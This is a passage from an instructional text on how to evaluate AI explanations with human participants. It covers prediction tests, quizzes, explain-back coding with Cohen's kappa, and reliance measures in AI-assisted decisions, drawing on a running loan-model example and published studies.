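Participants also rated five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55% correctness, 37% agreed, although the group's predictions were barely better than guesses. The ratings correlated with prediction accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43 depending on the statement. At the other levels, most correlations were close to zero. Even with fully correct heatmaps, the ratings correlated with accuracy mainly among people who predicted well. Among participants with accuracy below 80%, the correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.10, so researchers could not use the ratings to identify who needed more help.

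No participants saw the curves without a heatmap, so the experiment cannot show whether the less correct heatmaps misled them or just didn't help. The simulated AI was also always right, whereas a real model may follow a bad rule. Participants might then reject a faithful explanation because they know the rule is wrong.

### Explanations written by language models

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied counterfactual simulation to the explanations that language models write for their own answers. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, people will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. In a real example, GPT-4 answered that BLTs, which contain bacon, were hard to find in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority Morocco seldom eat pork. Readers would expect it to give the same answer about pork belly, but it answered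 that pork belly was not hard to find. The explanation was sensible but gave readers a wrong mental model of GPT-4.

In a study by Chen and colleagues, language models wrote ten related yes-or-no questions for each explanation. Participants judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied, and the researchers dropped the questions for which it implied none. Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the implied answer matched the AI's actual answer. If an explanation implies answers to six questions and five match, its precision is 83%. The researchers also measured generality, which is higher when the questions that remain are more varied.

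After reading GPT-4's explanations, people correctly predicted its answers to related questions 81% of the time (a measure called precision) when it reasoned step by step before answering, and 84% when it answered first and explained afterwards. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly, so if they did about as well on the related questions, people could have matched roughly three quarters of the answers just by knowing the facts. Participants did pay attention to the explanations, though, since precision fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers made a model justify an answer it had not chosen. Precision was almost unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation (the correlation was about 0.01), so training models to write explanations that people like may not make the models easier to predict.

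*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* included a condition without explanations, which Chen and colleagues' study lacked. Its 28 volunteers saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it. With the explanation, their accuracy rose only slightly, from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

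The volunteers' written reasons help explain this. They did well when the explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, such as a programme that provides free school lunches. A persuasive detail sometimes misled them. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

Accuracy also depended heavily on how the researchers wrote the related questions. With explanations, participants predicted 84% of answers correctly when the new question only replaced a word such as "all" with "some", but 40% when it changed an assumption behind the original. An evaluator could make the same explanations look good or bad by choosing one type of question, so the questions should reflect what users will want to predict.

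Language models acting as participants gained far more from the explanations than people did. A weaker model gained about 30 points on average and a stronger one about 15, while people gained two. On questions that people had also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

This is a reason for caution about studies without human participants, such as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026). In that study, GPT-5-mini predicted how three smaller models would answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Seeing the models' step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 18 to 24 points, while explanations the models wrote after answering raised it by only three to four. Templates that quoted the sentence with the most influence on the answer added 10 to 17 points, but more fluent prose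 that a language model wrote from attribution scores added only about two.

Hong and Roth then gave the predictor one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama by 24.0 points and about the other two models by an average of 18.2 points, so about three quarters of the gain came from information about the passage that would help predict any competent model. Evaluators can use the same control with people. If participants predict a lender's model equally well after reading another model's explanations, they have learned about lending in general rather than about the lender's model.

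Users' predictions are easy to score when the AI gives yes-or-no or short answers. Predictions of summaries and advice are harder to score because a model could write many acceptable versions and nobody will predict the exact wording. Chen and colleagues suggest showing participants the real output among fakes and asking them to pick it out. In 2025, Limpijankit and others extended counterfactual simulation to tasks where models generate longer text.

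### What a high score proves

A high score, clearly above that of people without explanations, shows that participants can predict what the AI will do on cases like those in the test. If all the test applications were for loans of 12 to 48 months from people with checking accounts, the score doesn't show whether participants can predict the AI's decisions for applicants without one. Evaluators can support a broader claim by including unusual applications and reporting the results for each type.

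The score does not show that participants know why the AI produces its outputs, since some predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern. It also does not show that they will make better decisions with the AI's help. A loan officer may be able to predict which applications the model will refuse without knowing which refusals are mistakes. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that simulation tests are poor predictors of success in real tasks.

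Participants may score low because the explanation is bad, but also because they misread the chart, forgot the training cases or saw too few of them. Before blaming the explanation, an evaluator can check whether participants know what the highlighting means, let them look back at earlier examples, and see whether their accuracy was still rising when training ended.

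## Quizzes and tasks in which users explain the AI back

Someone who predicts an AI's outputs correctly may still be wrong about how it works, as nine of the accurate predictors in Baer and colleagues' experiment were. Evaluators can check users' understanding by asking them about the AI directly. In a quiz, users answer questions that have a scoring key, such as which feature counted most against an applicant. In an explain-back task, they describe in their own words how the AI decides, and the evaluator compares the description with how it actually works.

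### Understanding as a set of abilities

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose that researchers define understanding by what a person can do with regard to a system. They sort these abilities into six groups, from the least to the most demanding:

| Ability | What it involves | A test with the loan model |
|---|---|---|
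| Recognising | Knowing what a piece of information refers to | Say what +0.135 beside the loan's length means |
| Assessing | Noticing when an output is inadequate | Pick out the refusals that look mistaken |
| Predicting | Anticipating the output | Predict the decision on a new application |
| Intervening | Changing the input or the system to get a chosen result | Find a change that would turn a refusal into an approval |
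| Explaining | Stating the causes of an output, or how the parts work together | Describe how the model decides |
| Designing | Specifying all the parts of a system and how they fit together | Draw up a model that meets the lender's requirements |

Speith and colleagues put intervening and explaining on the same level. Explaining requires people to put their knowledge into words, while intervening may require more technical skill. The order of the levels is only a tendency, so someone can have a demanding ability without an easier one. For example, an engineer who can explain every branch of the lender's model may know too little about lending to notice an absurd refusal.

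*In Terms of Explainability* (2026), which sets out requirements for systems that explain themselves, adopts this view and counts people as understanding something if they have "one or several" of the abilities. An applicant who can read the chart but do nothing else would therefore count as understanding. Researchers who claim that an explanation improved understanding need to say which ability improved.

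A ten-minute quiz can test only a few abilities, so the evaluator has to choose the ones the user needs. A refused loan applicant mainly needs to know what to change, while a loan officer needs to spot the AI's mistakes. An applicant who ranks the features perfectly may still not know which ones to change, or by how much.

### Writing the questions and the key

A quiz's correct answers have to come from the model. In the German loan data, having no checking account counts in an applicant's favour, so participants who rely on common sense will get a question about it wrong. Nearly everyone would guess that missed payments count against an applicant, so a correct answer about them is weak evidence that the explanation taught participants anything. A comparison group that takes the quiz without explanations shows which questions people can answer from general knowledge.

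If the model is opaque, evaluators can check the quiz's answer key by changing a feature and recording the model's output, or they can use a simple model whose workings are visible. Wrong options are most useful when they match mistakes people actually make, which evaluators can collect in pilot interviews.

Raw scores depend on the number of options, since a guesser averages 50% with two options and 20% with five. A common correction is:

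(score − chance) / (1 − chance)

This gives 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. A score of 60% becomes 0.2 with two options and 0.5 with five.

Ranking questions need partial credit, because someone who swaps two neighbouring features knows more than someone who reverses the whole list. Spearman's rank correlation provides it:

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose the true order of five features is loan length, checking account, credit history, amount and age. An applicant swaps the first two and the last two, so four features are each one place off. The score is 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24), or 0.8. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and random rankings average 0.

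### Testing knowledge of the model and its errors separately

In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) asked 42 people with experience of business decisions to predict hourly bike rentals with help from a model. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data, and it had picked up some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong wind. Curves showed participants how each feature contributed to the model's prediction. Some participants could also question a chatbot about the curves, while the others had a fixed set of written questions and answers.

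Participants practised on 16 cases with feedback, and the model predicted half of these badly. They then predicted rentals for new cases without feedback or assistance and answered eight questions about the model and eight about where it fails.

| Task | Where the right answers came from | Average result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the number of rentals | Real rentals | Error of 99.3 | The model's error of 120.6 |
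| Answer questions about the model (five options) | The model's own curves | About 48% correct | 20% by guessing |
| Choose the range of a feature where the model is badly wrong (six options) | A second model trained on all the data | About 33% correct | 17% by guessing |

After correction for guessing, participants scored about 0.35 on the quiz questions about the model and about 0.20 on those about its errors. They did as well as people who knew 35% and 20% of the answers, respectively, and guessed the rest.

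The first task measures decision quality, since participants were trying to estimate the real number of rentals, not the model's output. Anyone who knows that people avoid cycling in strong winds could improve on this model without learning how it works. Kruschel and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether participants learned the model, used intuition or picked up rules of thumb.

The chatbot group and the other group scored almost the same on the questions about the model (50% and 47%) and about its errors (34% and 31%). Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a much larger sample would change this. But with about 21 people per group, a two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power only if the true difference is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, so a moderate benefit remains possible. Everyone saw the curves, so the scores don't measure how much people learned from them.

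### Questions that the explanation cannot answer

An explanation describes only part of how a model works, and users may make assumptions about the rest without noticing. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) tested this with 316 people and a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Each participant saw either a SHAP chart or a set of ICE (individual conditional expectation) curves, which show how one applicant's score would change if a single feature rose or fell.

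Participants answered five questions about each of two new applicants:

| Question | Does the SHAP chart contain the answer? | Do the ICE curves? |
|---|---|---|
| Which two factors had the biggest impact on the score? | Yes | No |
| Did this feature's current value help or hurt? | Yes | No |
| Would a higher value raise or lower the score? | No | Yes |
| What single change would bring the score to 50? | No | Yes |
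| Does the same hold for all applicants? | No | No |

All ten quiz questions had the option "cannot tell from this explanation", which was the right answer to six of them. One group saw only the explanations. A second group could also question a chatbot before the quiz, and it pointed out when the explanation did not support an answer. A third group's chatbot did the same and also supplied another explanation that did support one. Neither chatbot was available during the quiz.

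| Correct answers | Explanation only | Chatbot that states the limits | Chatbot that also fills the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| SHAP, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The unanswerable questions showed that people drew conclusions the SHAP chart did not support. A quiz with only answerable questions would have suggested that most people understood the chart. In earlier interviews, one participant reasoned that because three features had contributed negatively, "we need to increase them", but a SHAP chart does not show what would happen if a feature increased.

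Test-taking habits may explain some of the low scores, because people expect a quiz question to have an answer and may hesitate to choose "cannot tell" six times out of ten. Someone who chose it every time would get all the unanswerable questions right and all the others wrong, so evaluators need to report scores for both kinds of question. Both scores rose among chatbot users with the SHAP chart, so they had not simply become more cautious. However, Xuan and colleagues had programmed the chatbots with the misreadings they found in the interviews, and the quiz tested much the same misreadings. The gains may be smaller for mistakes the designers did not anticipate.

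In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026), Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla asked five people with healthcare backgrounds to examine a model that predicts heart disease, using a chatbot and a dashboard, and to answer six questions with each. Participants were to write "I cannot tell" if they could not find an answer with reasonable effort. This answer therefore recorded a failure of the interface, whereas in Xuan and colleagues' quiz it showed that a participant had recognised a limit of the explanation. Two people gave up on describing the dataset with the dashboard.

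When asked which feature had contributed most to one patient's prediction, all five dashboard users wrongly named the feature that mattered most across all patients. With the chatbot, four of the five answered the equivalent question correctly. One person, asked to describe the model behind the predictions, instead named the language model that ran the chatbot. Barbu and colleagues had recruited ten people but excluded five whose answers showed signs of AI assistance or other dishonesty. The remaining sample is too small to show how common these confusions are.

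### Scoring answers in the user's own words

Multiple-choice questions can only detect mistakes that the evaluator thought of. In an explain-back task, participants might answer the question "How does the system decide whether to approve a loan?" in a few sentences. The evaluator then needs a coding scheme, a written set of rules for turning answers into scores.

For the loan model, the scheme could list three facts: longer loans count against the applicant, having no checking account counts in the applicant's favour, and the two together decide most cases. Coders mark each fact as correct, wrong or missing. They also count false claims, so a participant cannot score well by mentioning every feature. The scheme should include sample answers for borderline cases, such as "it looks at your account", which names a feature but not its effect.

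*ReTrace* (2025) tested two interactive displays of the step-by-step text that a language model writes before it answers. Eighteen people summarised the model's strategy with each display and with the plain text. Two researchers scored each summary as insufficient (0), partial (1) or complete (2) without knowing which version the participant had seen, and settled disagreements by discussion. The median score was 1.5 with either display and 1.0 with the plain text.

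Discussion produces a final score, but it can hide how often the coders disagreed. Evaluators therefore have both coders score the answers independently, and calculate their agreement before any discussion. Cohen's kappa is the usual measure, because it allows for agreement by chance. Suppose two coders judge 50 descriptions of the loan model:

| | Coder B: correct | Coder B: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
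| Coder A: correct | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Coder A: incorrect | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Total | 17 | 33 | 50 |

They agree on 42 of 50 answers, or 0.84. If each had handed out the same number of "correct" and "incorrect" codes at random, they would have agreed on (15/50 × 17/50) + (35/50 × 33/50), or 0.564. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible:

kappa = (0.84 − 0.564) / (1 − 0.564) ≈ 0.63

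Researchers often describe kappa values above 0.6 as substantial agreement. Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement if almost all answers fall into one category, as happens when few participants understand the AI. For example, if two coders agree that one answer is correct and 45 are incorrect, but split on four others, with each calling two of the four correct, raw agreement is 92% but kappa is only 0.29. The coders agree that most participants failed but mostly disagree about which ones succeeded, so it is worth reporting the whole table along with kappa.

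A high kappa shows that coders apply the scheme consistently, but if the scheme is wrong about the model, they will agree on the wrong scores.

### What readers infer from a language model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users may read this text as an account of how the model reached its answer. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) had readers rate the statement "I understood the reasoning followed by the model", which measures perceived understanding. Other researchers have tested what readers can correctly infer.

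In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) gave 80 people with university degrees 50 questions about how two models had solved simple maths problems. Participants saw the reasoning up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. They chose the one whose removal would make the model write something different in place of the target. To create the answer key, the researchers had deleted each earlier sentence in turn and let the model write the target sentence again.

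In one question, the target sentence gives the length of a runner's sprints as 60 metres. The right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without that sentence the model instead began planning what to work out first. An earlier sentence that states the length is the obvious choice, but it is wrong.

Participants averaged 29%, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best scored 48%. They got 37.8% right for DeepSeek-R1 but 20.9% for Qwen3, which is below chance and suggests that the wrong options looked more plausible than the right ones. Even on the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

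These scores are evidence that readers cannot tell which sentences cause the next one, not that they misunderstood the solution. A sentence counted as important if deleting it changed the next one, even if the final answer would have stayed the same. A fact stated twice could count as unimportant because the model still had the other copy. Most users care more about whether the reasoning is sound than about what caused a particular sentence.

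*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested whether readers could check an AI's reasoning. Fifty participants read GPT-5's solutions in six formats. Some solutions contained one planted error. Participants chose the step they thought was wrong, "no error" or "I cannot determine". Solutions had about four steps, which made about six options in total, so a random choice would find the error roughly one time in six.

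Readers located 95.5% of the errors in plain step-by-step reasoning but 52.2% in a format that sets out a general template and then fills it in. They reported errors in 7.7% of the correct plain solutions and in 20.8% of those in the worst format, which splits a problem into smaller ones. Each percentage would fit about two dozen answers, such as 21 of 22 or 12 of 23, so the smaller differences could easily be chance. The mix of errors also varied between formats, because the researchers planted errors in factual questions for only two of them, including the template format. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) used planted errors with a larger sample of 125 students, who each checked ten maths explanations.

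Lim and colleagues also asked which step led most directly to the answer. They had no answer key for this question, so they measured how far readers agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha. It ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement, so readers of the same text often chose different steps.

### Copying, coaching and forgetting

Some questions test only whether people can find the answer on the screen. In *ReTrace*, participants estimated what share of the model's reasoning consisted of checking its own work. Their median error was 14.6 percentage points with plain text and 0.3 with the new displays, because the displays showed the share for each phase. This is good evidence that people could read the displays, but it is not evidence that they knew more about the model once the displays were gone.

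Evaluators can remove the explanation before the quiz, or leave it available and ask questions that require participants to combine two pieces of information. The choice should match how people will use the explanation in practice. A refused applicant can consult his letter while deciding what to do, so an open-book test is fair to him. A loan officer who gets an hour's training and no manual should take the test from memory.

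Questions can also teach participants about the system. When an evaluator asks whether the missing checking account counted for or against him, the applicant learns that the account probably mattered. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, warn that experimental procedures tacitly make participants explain the system to themselves. Participants may therefore work out things during the study that an ordinary user would never have thought about. Evaluators can limit this effect by asking for the free description first and then the multiple-choice questions, with no way to go back. The order of quizzes and ratings matters too, since people may rate their own understanding lower after a quiz.

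Explain-back tasks underestimate people who know more than they can say. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier and others, 2023) distinguishes "enabledness", knowing how to do or decide something, from "comprehension", knowing that something is the case. An experienced officer may sense which applications the model will misjudge but struggle to describe the pattern. She could show this knowledge by sorting applications or choosing the best of several written rules. Mueller and colleagues recommend following prediction tasks with interviews, which lets evaluators compare what people can do with what they can say.

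None of the four 2026 experiments tested participants again on a later day. Xuan and colleagues' study took 14 minutes on average and Kruschel and colleagues' took 74, so even without the chatbot, participants had to remember what they had learned only briefly. An officer may use a system for months after a single training session. To find out how much people retain, an evaluator could invite participants back after two weeks and give them new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Some will not return, and those who do may be the ones who learned most, so the evaluator should compare the two groups' first scores.

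## Decision tasks done with the AI's help

Loan officers use a model to decide who gets a loan, so an evaluator can also judge an explanation by its effect on their decisions. In a decision task, participants receive an AI's advice on cases with known right answers. The evaluator counts how often they decide correctly and how often they follow wrong advice.

### Deciding before and after the advice

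The standard procedure has three steps for each case:

1. The officer reads an application and decides without help.
2. She sees the AI's recommendation, with or without an explanation depending on her group.
3. She decides again, keeping or changing her first answer.

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), participants answer once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards. This procedure comes from older research on how people use advice from other people. Without the first answer, an evaluator who sees a participant agree with the AI cannot tell whether she followed its advice or would have made the same decision anyway.

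Alternatively, the evaluator can show the advice together with the case. This takes less time and resembles workplaces where the recommendation is already on the screen when an officer opens a file. The evaluator then needs a separate group without AI to learn how people decide alone. Comparing the groups gives the average effect of the advice but does not show which decisions it changed.

Asking participants to answer before they see the AI's advice may change their behaviour. An officer who has already refused an application may defend her decision, while one who sees the recommendation first may never form her own view. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study in which measures that made people think harder, such as a wait before the explanation appeared, reduced overreliance but also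 made people follow correct advice less often. An experiment that asks for an answer first may therefore underestimate overreliance in a workplace that shows the advice immediately.

### Scoring the decisions

Suppose officers make 100 decisions in two steps and change an answer only when the AI disagrees with it:

| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 28 |
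| Right | Wrong | 20 | 8 |
| Right | Right | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

The officers alone were right in 50 of the 100 cases, and the AI alone in 70. Team accuracy, meaning the share of final decisions that were correct, was 66%. The AI's help raised the officers' accuracy by 16 percentage points, but the lender would have got more correct decisions by letting the AI decide alone. Researchers call it complementary performance when the team is more accurate than both the human alone and the AI alone.

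The simplest measure of overreliance is the share of wrong advice that people follow, here 22 of 30 cases, or 73%. In ten of those cases, however, the officers had already made the same mistake themselves, so the AI had not misled them. Schemmer and colleagues therefore leave out all cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, and calculate two shares from the rest:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of wrong first answers that people correct by following right advice: 28 / 40 = 0.70.
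- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of right first answers that people keep against wrong advice: 8 / 20 = 0.40.

An officer who always copies the AI scores 1 and 0, and one who always ignores it scores 0 and 1. One who tosses a coin at every disagreement averages 0.5 and 0.5. Each pair adds up to 1 because none of the three treats right advice differently from wrong advice. The officers in the example switched in 70% of disagreements when the AI was right and in 60% when it was wrong. Their scores of 0.70 and 0.40 add up to 1.10, so they were only slightly able to tell right advice from wrong.

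Other researchers score the same decisions differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews three main approaches and finds little research on whether they are valid across fields. An officer who fixes her mistake by following correct advice is scored as showing "correct AI reliance" under one approach and "beneficial over-reliance" under another. Readers can recalculate any of these measures if the evaluator publishes the counts in a table like the one above.

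Asking people how much they rely on an AI is a poor substitute for measuring how often they follow its recommendations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between the two measures was 0.43, so stated reliance accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often participants followed the AI.

### Spotting fake hotel reviews

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people recruited through Prolific, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI classified 86% of such reviews correctly, but the researchers picked a set in which it was right exactly half the time. One group saw only the AI's classification, while the other also saw the words that had influenced it, highlighted by LIME.

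| | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Wrong first answers corrected by right advice | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Right first answers kept against wrong advice | 71.9% | 69.5% |

The advice lowered accuracy by 1.6 points in the first group and raised it by 2.5 points in the second, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). However, the two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly, and neither group did significantly better than it had without the AI.

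Schemmer and colleagues argue that the explanations did more than make people follow the AI more often, because the share of right answers that people kept did not fall significantly. This inference is weak because their figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about ten percentage points to a rise of about five. Each person also had only about four disagreements of each kind, so a single decision could change their share by 25 points.

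*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people whose explanations included examples corrected more of their wrong answers than people with feature-based explanations. But they also kept fewer of their right answers than people without explanations. The examples seem to have made them more willing to change their answers, whether or not the AI was right.

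A score that combines following right advice with overriding wrong advice can rise even when people override wrong advice no more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised this overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them. The researchers caution that the gain doesn't show that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise the combined score.

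### When the AI is no better than its users

In early experiments, researchers often credited explanations with gains that participants could have achieved by copying the AI's answers. In one experiment, people correctly detected 51.1% of fake reviews on their own and 74.6% with the help of an AI and its explanations, while the AI alone reached 87.0%. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in all the recent studies they compared, with the AI alone outperforming the human-AI team.

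They therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people through Mechanical Turk, and about 100 in each condition passed the screening and finished. Participants judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. They saw the AI's advice immediately. In the review tasks, they learned after each answer whether it was right, and they earned an extra bonus if their accuracy exceeded 90%. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, so nobody could earn that bonus by copying it.

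The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The other groups also saw an explanation of the AI's top answer, of its top two answers, or of one or both depending on the AI's confidence. LIME produced some of these explanations and a human expert wrote others.

For beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's advice and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of its preferred answer reached 88%. In every condition of all three tasks, people working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but no explanation, including the expert's, significantly improved on showing the advice and confidence.

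Splitting the results by whether the AI was right shows why. Explaining the AI's preferred answer tended to raise people's accuracy when that answer was right. When it was wrong, the explanation lowered their accuracy on beer reviews and law questions. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily see its mistakes there and became more sceptical of the AI.

For beer reviews, participants who saw expert explanations that adapted to the AI's confidence made no better decisions than those who saw only the confidence, yet more of them found the AI's assistance useful (70% compared with 57%).

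The confidence figure already indicated which recommendations were doubtful, so it was harder for explanations to provide an added benefit. The experiment did not test whether explanations would help people who have no such indication.

### When the explanation makes mistakes easy to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that people in such experiments ignored explanations because checking one took about as much effort as doing the task. They tested this on 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time. To explain each answer, it highlighted a path to the exit it had named, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

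| What the researchers changed | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|
| Added the highlighted path to the advice | Lower in large mazes (50 by 50 squares); no clear difference in small or medium ones |
| Replaced the highlighted path with written directions ("left, up, right") | Higher |
| Coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall | 0% in a group of 15 people |
| Raised the bonus for a correct maze from 1 to 50 cents | Lower |

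In a fifth experiment, people put a higher monetary value on explanations when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to read. The results support the idea that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right. Overreliance therefore depends partly on the task and the pay, and an evaluator who pays a flat fee for tedious work may find more overreliance than exists in the workplace.

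A path through a maze is an unusually good explanation because users can easily check it. If the path crosses a wall, the answer is wrong. A SHAP score of +0.135 for the length of a loan can't be checked this way. The closest equivalent in lending would be an explanation that quotes the payslip line from which the AI took the applicant's income, so that a loan officer could spot a misread figure in seconds.

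The maze experiments also did not test whether participants understood the AI. Participants did not need to know how the AI searched for exits to reject a path that went through a wall.

### What the pooled evidence shows

Haag's meta-analysis, with data from 7,706 participants, found that explanations add little to an AI's advice on average, though particular explanations may do better or worse. It found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples.

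*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images. Of the 47 that included a comparison without explanations, 26 reported a benefit, 33 no effect and 14 harm. These total more than 47 because a study could find a benefit in one condition and harm in another. Müller warns against reading much into these counts, which ignore effect sizes. Only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests.

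Saliency maps helped fairly consistently when people had to find out whether an AI relied on something it should not, such as the background of a photograph. They rarely helped people classify images themselves, except when used for teaching. People who saw the maps while learning to tell similar categories apart classified images more accurately in a later test.

In tasks about the AI, saliency maps were mostly useful when its output was wrong, because they drew attention to the error. When people had to classify the image, the maps were useful only if the AI was right. Studies of the same saliency maps can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they differ in the task or in how often the AI is right.

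A wider meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others (2024) compared teams of people and AI with the better of the two working alone. Across 74 studies, the teams did slightly worse on average than this baseline. They tended to beat it when people were better than the AI at the task and to fall short when the AI was better. Explanations made no clear difference to team performance.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 studies and found that most gave participants little chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical study had one session, 30 cases and no practice, and never told participants whether they had been right. Only ten studies included conditions with such feedback. The table shows how far teams were above or below the better of the human and the AI alone, in standard deviations:

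| Conditions | Average difference | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Feedback may help people learn which explanations accompany bad advice. But the last row is based on only 24 results, and its interval includes zero. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. The figures also compare human-AI teams with people or AI working alone, so they do not show how the same teams would have done without explanations.

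Evaluators can still act on this finding by including a practice phase with feedback if users will have one at work. Loan officers may wait years to learn how a loan turned out, so an experiment that corrects them after every decision would give them an advantage they lack on the job.

### Tests with professionals

The few tests with professionals have found little gain from explanations. In an experiment by Amarasinghe and others, fraud analysts reviewed online transactions with a model's help. Explanations from LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, which traces a prediction through a model's decision trees, brought no measurable gain.

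Müller's review similarly found that saliency maps usually did not help medical experts classify images and did not help sonar experts find mines. In one study, the maps led doctors to see disease in images that showed none. However, only six of the 68 studies tested people in their own field of expertise, and most of the others used lay people.

Heatmaps show people where to look, which an expert may already know. Similarly, a loan officer does not need SHAP to know that missed payments matter. She might benefit more from a warning that the model was trained on few applicants with seasonal income.

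### Why decisions and understanding can diverge

People can make better decisions with an AI's help without understanding it any better, since they may simply copy an AI that is more accurate than they are. Evaluators can detect this by comparing the team's accuracy with that of the AI alone and by checking how often people follow wrong advice. If people who see explanations follow both right and wrong advice more often than people who don't, the explanations have made them more compliant.

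Users can also come to understand a model better without making better decisions. If officers already decide as well as the information in the file allows, learning more about the model can't help them. It also can't help them catch errors that have no recognisable pattern. Schemmer and colleagues point out that the best policy in that case is to always follow the AI if it is better on average than the user, and never if it is worse. An officer who knows that the model misjudges seasonal workers can correct that mistake only if some of her cases involve them. A null result in a decision task therefore does not prove that users learned nothing.

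### Calculating the possible gain before testing people

An experiment cannot find a benefit from explanations that the task does not allow. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose calculating the largest possible benefit beforehand. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each kind of case turns out well. This decision-maker gains nothing from a typical explanation, because a program computes it from the case and the model's output and it adds no information to them. People may still gain from it, because they overlook or misjudge some of the information in front of them.

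Guo and colleagues define three quantities:

- **The theoretic value** is the difference between the best possible results with the information in each case and the best possible results without looking at individual cases.
- **The human-complementary value** is the part of the possible improvement that people's decisions without explanations have not already captured.
- **The behavioural value** is the change that an experiment measures when people receive the explanation.

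An evaluator can calculate the theoretic value from past cases alone. The human-complementary value also requires a sample of human decisions, which the evaluator can collect before showing anyone an explanation.

Suppose a lender has records of 100 past loans and scores each decision as right or wrong. For simplicity, the only useful information in the files is the length of the loan:

| Loans | Number | Repaid | Best decision | Right decisions |
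|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50 | 45 | Approve | 45 |
| Long | 50 | 20 | Refuse | 30 |
| All | 100 | 65 | | 75 |

The best policy without looking at the files is to approve every loan, which is right 65 times out of 100. Using the files raises this to 75, so the theoretic value is 10 percentage points.

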